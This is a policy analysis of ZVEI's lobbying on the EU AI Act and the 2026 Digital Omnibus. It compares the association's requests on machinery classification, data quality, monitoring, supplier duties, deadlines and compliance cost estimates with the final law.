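Workers lose a protection even if the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which those workers will be subject. Article 26 no longer applies to machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. The Machinery Regulation deals with products, so it is unlikely to impose duties on employers. ZVEI had objected to regulating users in product law since 2021, and for machinery it has now largely got what it wanted. The loss of this protection is hard to reconcile with ZVEI's assurance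 that the change would not weaken the Act's requirements.

The Omnibus also changed Article 6 for the products it did not move. The definition of a safety component still includes "property", and its two alternatives are still separate. But systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and similar purposes no longer count as safety components. A further paragraph provides that any such system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, but does not mention property.

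The simple quality control that worried ZVEI in 2021 is therefore not high-risk, but the brake monitor is. The bearing monitor is harder to classify. It could count as performance optimisation, but under the new definition a component also fulfils a safety function if its purpose is to prevent risks to property, and a seized bearing damages the press. The manufacturer probably has the better argument for keeping it out of the high-risk class, because lawmakers wrote in the recitals that they wanted to narrow the class. The classification still matters after the move to Section B, since the delegated acts will cover only machinery AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1).

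ZVEI got nearly everything it had asked for on radio equipment. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The new paragraph gives radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples, so the AI in the connected oven is no longer high-risk. Radio equipment as a whole is not exempt, because the directive remains on the list. The change is also narrower than ZVEI's 2023 test. It does not exempt the AI that monitors the press's hydraulic oil, because the press needs third-party assessment for safety reasons.

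By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where AI Act duties may be limited for the laws still in Section A. It can allow such limits only where the product's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Medical devices will depend on this mechanism, although the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B.

Industry associations wanted more than the deal gave them. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the European digital industry federation DIGITALEUROPE celebrated the machinery change but complained that medical technology had been left behind. It said the machinery change would save a typical smaller firm up to €600,000 in the first year, far more than the Commission estimates that ZVEI cited. The German digital association Bitkom also welcomed the deal in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) but said it fell short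 of what was possible. Consumer advocates worried instead that protection would decline, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

On 5 June 2026, four weeks after the deal, ZVEI's entry in the Lobbyregister still contained its demand for a full exemption.

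## Which duties did ZVEI call unworkable, and which were changed?

ZVEI complained that the Commission had added too many duties to the NLF, from risk management to monitoring after the sale. In its *Comments on the EU Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), ZVEI argued that these duties would burden smaller providers in particular, and that it was unclear how a given AI technique could meet some of them because they were still being actively researched. ZVEI thought the risk analysis in existing product law had worked well enough.

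Lawmakers thought that AI brings risks of its own. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency, and describe the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. This reasoning is convincing for a lift that uses a camera to detect people in the doorway. Tests of the motor and brakes will not show that the camera misses wheelchairs because too few appeared in its training pictures. The reasoning is less convincing for medical devices, whose makers already have to produce clinical evidence.

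Some of ZVEI's requests concerned only a few words. The table compares them with the *EU AI Act* as adopted in 2024.

| Provision | 2021 proposal | ZVEI's request | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets, Article 10(3) | "free of errors and complete" | Delete these words | The same words, but only "to the best extent possible" |
| Risks to analyse, Article 9 | All "known and foreseeable" risks | Only risks to health, safety, or fundamental rights and freedoms | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
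| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" | Add "to the extent that can be reasonably expected" | An "appropriate level" |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | Includes "own use" | First use "by the intended user" | Includes "own use" |
| Substantial modification, Article 3(23) | Any later change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Only changes "not foreseen by the provider" | Only changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" |

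### Data and risks

ZVEI would have preferred to leave the rules on data to standards, which can keep up with technical progress. Failing that, it wanted lawmakers to delete the words "free of errors and complete". The German version, ZVEI's *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für eine Verordnung* (2021), makes this request explicitly. ZVEI argued that real data sets often have gaps, that perfect data do not guarantee a safe or fair system, that the effort of removing errors has to be proportionate to the benefit, and that some test sets even need errors.

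For example, a network that detects fractures in X-rays is trained on images labelled by radiologists, who miss some fractures. Read literally, the 2021 wording would have made a single wrong label a breach, so ZVEI was right that nobody could comply. It was also right about test sets, since a tester may include blurred images on purpose to see how well the network performs on them. But deleting the words would have left no explicit duty to correct the labels. The final wording is better than either the 2021 wording or deletion because it requires the maker to correct what it reasonably can.

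ZVEI's draft also changed "shall" to "should" in the requirement that data be relevant and representative, which would have turned the duty into a recommendation. This may have been a drafting error, because the next sentence of the draft kept "shall".

The final law is stricter on logs than the 2021 proposal. In 2023 ZVEI warned that record-keeping could make products unusable if they lacked storage for large amounts of data. The law limits logging to events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring, but it also requires firms to keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas the proposal set no minimum period.

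ZVEI asked lawmakers to clarify which risks Article 9 required firms to analyse, because the proposal's wording could include financial risks or delays in development. Authorities were unlikely to read it that way, but the clarification was easy to make, and lawmakers agreed to it. They rejected ZVEI's broader complaint, repeated in 2023, that a continuous risk management system on top of the conformity assessment was too much. However, they allowed firms to combine this system with risk management they already carry out under other EU laws.

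That is of limited help to medical device makers. They already follow a harmonised standard for risk management, EN ISO 14971, but, as ZVEI complained in June 2025, they still have to work out what the AI Act adds to it. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on this.

On Article 15, ZVEI argued that market expectations differ for software and hardware. This is a poor reason to lower the standard for a safety system. People may be used to software that crashes, but a lift passenger did not choose the camera and cannot judge how reliable it is. Lawmakers left out ZVEI's phrase, but they softened a neighbouring paragraph to say that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors.

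ZVEI did better on cybersecurity. It wanted the AI Act's rules to match the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that law, a high-risk AI system that meets the law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus added a reference to this rule to the AI Act.

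### Quality management and monitoring

ZVEI made two requests on quality management that are hard to reconcile. In its comments on Article 16, it argued that the conformity assessment and the technical documentation made a quality management system unnecessary. In its comments on Article 17, it asked only that firms be allowed to rely on an existing system, such as one based on ISO 9001.

The second request was more sensible. A conformity assessment examines a particular design, while a quality management system governs how the firm handles every later update. Article 17 still requires such a system and lists thirteen elements, including data management and incident reporting. Firms that need a quality management system under another EU law, such as medical device makers, may add these elements to it. This provision does not cover firms that follow the voluntary ISO 9001 standard, but Article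 17 does not require them to build a second system. They have to add what ISO 9001 lacks, such as procedures for training data.

The Digital Omnibus both eased and tightened these rules. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may now meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, an option previously open only to microenterprises. But for products that remain directly under the AI Act, the conformity assessment now expressly includes the AI quality management system, so if a manufacturer uses a notified body, that body must check the system too. The recitals call this change a technical correction.

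ZVEI called the duty to monitor systems after the sale "not feasible" and wanted the article (61 in the proposal, 72 in the law) cut substantially. A provider can analyse only the data it can get, and data protection, competition or copyright law may restrict its access. Suppliers often don't see how the final product performs. ZVEI also objected to integrating the new monitoring into existing systems, because those cover only a product's functioning and safety. This seems inconsistent with its wish to use existing systems for quality management.

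The data is hard to get, but that is a better argument for securing access by contract than for dropping the duty. A lift camera that worked in the test tower may fail in a glass lobby when the sun is low, and the manufacturer will learn of this only from lifts in use. Article 72 keeps the duty but lets product makers choose whether to integrate it into their existing monitoring. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

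### Who answers for bought-in AI?

Many electrical products contain software from other firms. Under the 2021 proposal, a manufacturer that sold another firm's AI in its product under its own name took on all the duties of the AI's provider. ZVEI objected that a manufacturer could not write technical documentation for a system whose inner workings the supplier would never disclose. It wanted the manufacturer to have only some of the duties and the supplier to remain responsible as well.

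In 2023 ZVEI also asked for clear limits on passing sensitive information about data sets and source code along the supply chain. These demands are in tension. The lift manufacturer needs to know how its supplier trained the camera, but the supplier wants to keep that secret, and ZVEI represents both kinds of firm.

The European Union made the lift manufacturer the provider, with the full set of duties, so authorities have one firm to approach when something goes wrong. In return, Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the manufacturer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs. Article 25's trade secrets clause refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4, so a supplier has to rely mainly on its contract and on general trade secrets law.

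The Omnibus further strengthened the manufacturer's position by introducing fines for breaches of Article 25(4) and Article 25(2). Article 25(2) applies when another firm rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a high-risk purpose to one that was not high-risk. That firm becomes the provider, and the original provider must give it documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

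The 2024 law's definition of a substantial modification is close to ZVEI's but harder to abuse. ZVEI's wording would have let a provider claim afterwards that it had foreseen a change, whereas the law requires the change to appear in the initial conformity assessment. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its camera software every month can document this at the start and avoid a new assessment each time.

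ZVEI's demand to take users out of the law failed. ZVEI argued that Article 114 of the EU treaty, the legal basis for harmonising the internal market, could support rules on selling a product but not on using it, and that contracts and product liability law should deal with use. But some protections depend on the user. A manufacturer can build in an alarm, but only the user can assign someone to respond to it. Contracts also do little for outsiders, such as a job applicant assessed by software that an employer bought. Article 26 requires users, which the law calls deployers, to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

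ZVEI also objected to covering providers outside the EU whenever someone used their system's output inside it, because providers often could not know that this was happening. The article still covers them, but a recital limits this to output intended for use in the EU.

The final law also kept "own use". ZVEI worried about firms that develop AI only for in-house use or experiments. The law largely meets the concern about experiments, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It does not exempt an employer that writes its own recruitment software and uses it on real applicants, and there is no good reason it should. ZVEI's wording might not have exempted that employer either, since a firm can be the intended user of its own system. The Machinery Directive, which ZVEI used as a model elsewhere, also covers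 machines that firms build for themselves.

### Two additions from the negotiations

In 2023, Parliament wanted most deployers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. ZVEI demanded "no blanket fundamental rights check" that year, objecting that industrial firms could not foresee how much the assessment would require of them.

Article 27 is much narrower than Parliament's version. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers only uses listed in Annex III, so a factory does not need a fundamental rights assessment for the AI in its machines. The narrower duty suits ZVEI and is reasonable for an industrial press, but it is harder to defend for recruitment software, which a private manufacturer can use without assessing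 the effects on applicants' rights. The provider must still consider fundamental rights under Article 9, as ZVEI's 2021 wording would have required.

ZVEI asked for light rules on foundation models, which the law calls general-purpose AI models, but did not name any duty to drop. The final rules have two levels. All providers of such models must document them, inform the firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025.

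ZVEI's members are more likely to build on general-purpose AI models than to train them, so the duty to inform downstream firms helps them. By June 2025 ZVEI was worried that a firm that adapted a language model for its own products might itself become a provider, with duties it could not fulfil without inside knowledge of the model. The Commission largely settled this in guidelines a month later. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the indicative threshold they set for becoming a provider, which is one third of the compute used to train the original model.

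### Why 36 months?

ZVEI demanded at least 36 months because a delay at any of several stages can keep a safe product off the market. If standards are missing at the deadline, some manufacturers that could otherwise assess their products alone may need a notified body. A notified body first needs accreditation, official designation and staff who understand AI, and in 2023 ZVEI reported a severe shortage of such specialists.

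This reasoning applies fully only to products that their makers may assess alone if standards exist but that otherwise need a notified body. Providers of most Annex III systems may assess them alone even without standards. Most medical devices with AI need a notified body whether or not standards exist, though a shortage of notified bodies also hurts their makers.

Deleting Article 41, on common specifications, as ZVEI wanted, would have made this problem worse. If standards are late, common specifications are the other way for a manufacturer to keep the right to assess its product alone. The final article restricts them to cases where the standards bodies have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline or delivered inadequate work. That is close to the temporary fallback that the European federations had accepted. Firms may also depart from common specifications if they can justify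 an equivalent solution, so the specifications are not strictly mandatory, although ZVEI had feared in 2023 that they would be.

The 2024 law gave ZVEI the 36 months it had wanted for AI in regulated products, until 2 August 2027. It set 24 months for Annex III uses, until 2 August 2026. In June 2025 ZVEI wrote that the first standards, due at the end of 2024, would be about two years late. It now wanted the duties to start 24 months after the standards were published, which by its estimate would have been around the end of 2028.

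ZVEI suggested letting manufacturers assess their own products until the standards were available. This would have prevented a queue at the notified bodies, but it would also have removed the outside check when manufacturers had the least guidance on what the law required.

The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, about 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force. Both periods are longer than ZVEI requested in 2023. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, with these dates as the latest possible, but lawmakers chose fixed dates for legal certainty. If the standards are late again, manufacturers will again have to prepare without them.

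Notified bodies also got some relief. Those already authorised under a product law may assess high-risk AI if they meet certain conditions. They have until late January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

For series products, an exception for models already on sale may matter more than the new dates. If a firm has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lift camera launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without meeting them. The delay and the exception reduce the burden on manufacturers but make passengers wait longer for the protection.

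### What would compliance cost?

A heading in ZVEI's *Aus Fehlern lernen* ("Learning from mistakes"), from May 2024, put the cost of AI regulation for small and medium-sized firms at about €300,000 per product. The text below it gave this as the average amount a firm with 50 employees would spend to sell one AI product in its first year on the market. A year later, ZVEI wrote that the conformity assessment procedure for an AI product could cost over €300,000. The first paper cites a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the Commission, and the second refers only to a Commission study, probably the same one.

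Neither description is a good guide to what a typical manufacturer would pay. Renda and colleagues put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at roughly €193,000 to €330,000, which accounts for most of a sum this size. A firm pays this once, not for every product, and pays much less if it already has such a system. Renda and colleagues made this point in 2021, after the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had used their figures to predict heavy costs for small firms. They also stressed that the costs apply only to high-risk systems, a limit that ZVEI's heading omits. In 2026 ZVEI itself quoted a much lower range for firms with existing systems, which supports their reply. However, a figure near €300,000 is not absurd for a start-up with no quality management system and a single high-risk product.

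ZVEI's survey of its members, published in June 2025, is also weaker evidence than it looks. 85% of the firms said that the Act in its current form did not increase competitiveness, but a firm that expected no effect would give the same answer as one that expected harm. ZVEI does not say when it conducted the survey, and firms with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The finding that 65% did not yet know how they would implement the Act is more credible, because the standards they needed for this were missing.

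In the same paper, 40% of firms in the industry called AI very important for their business model, compared with 66% in ZVEI's 2021 survey, though the two samples may differ. The biggest obstacles were unclear economic benefits, missing data or fear of data misuse, and a shortage of skilled staff. ZVEI did not list the AI Act among them, but said that heavy regulation in Germany made failed AI projects very expensive and firms less willing to experiment.
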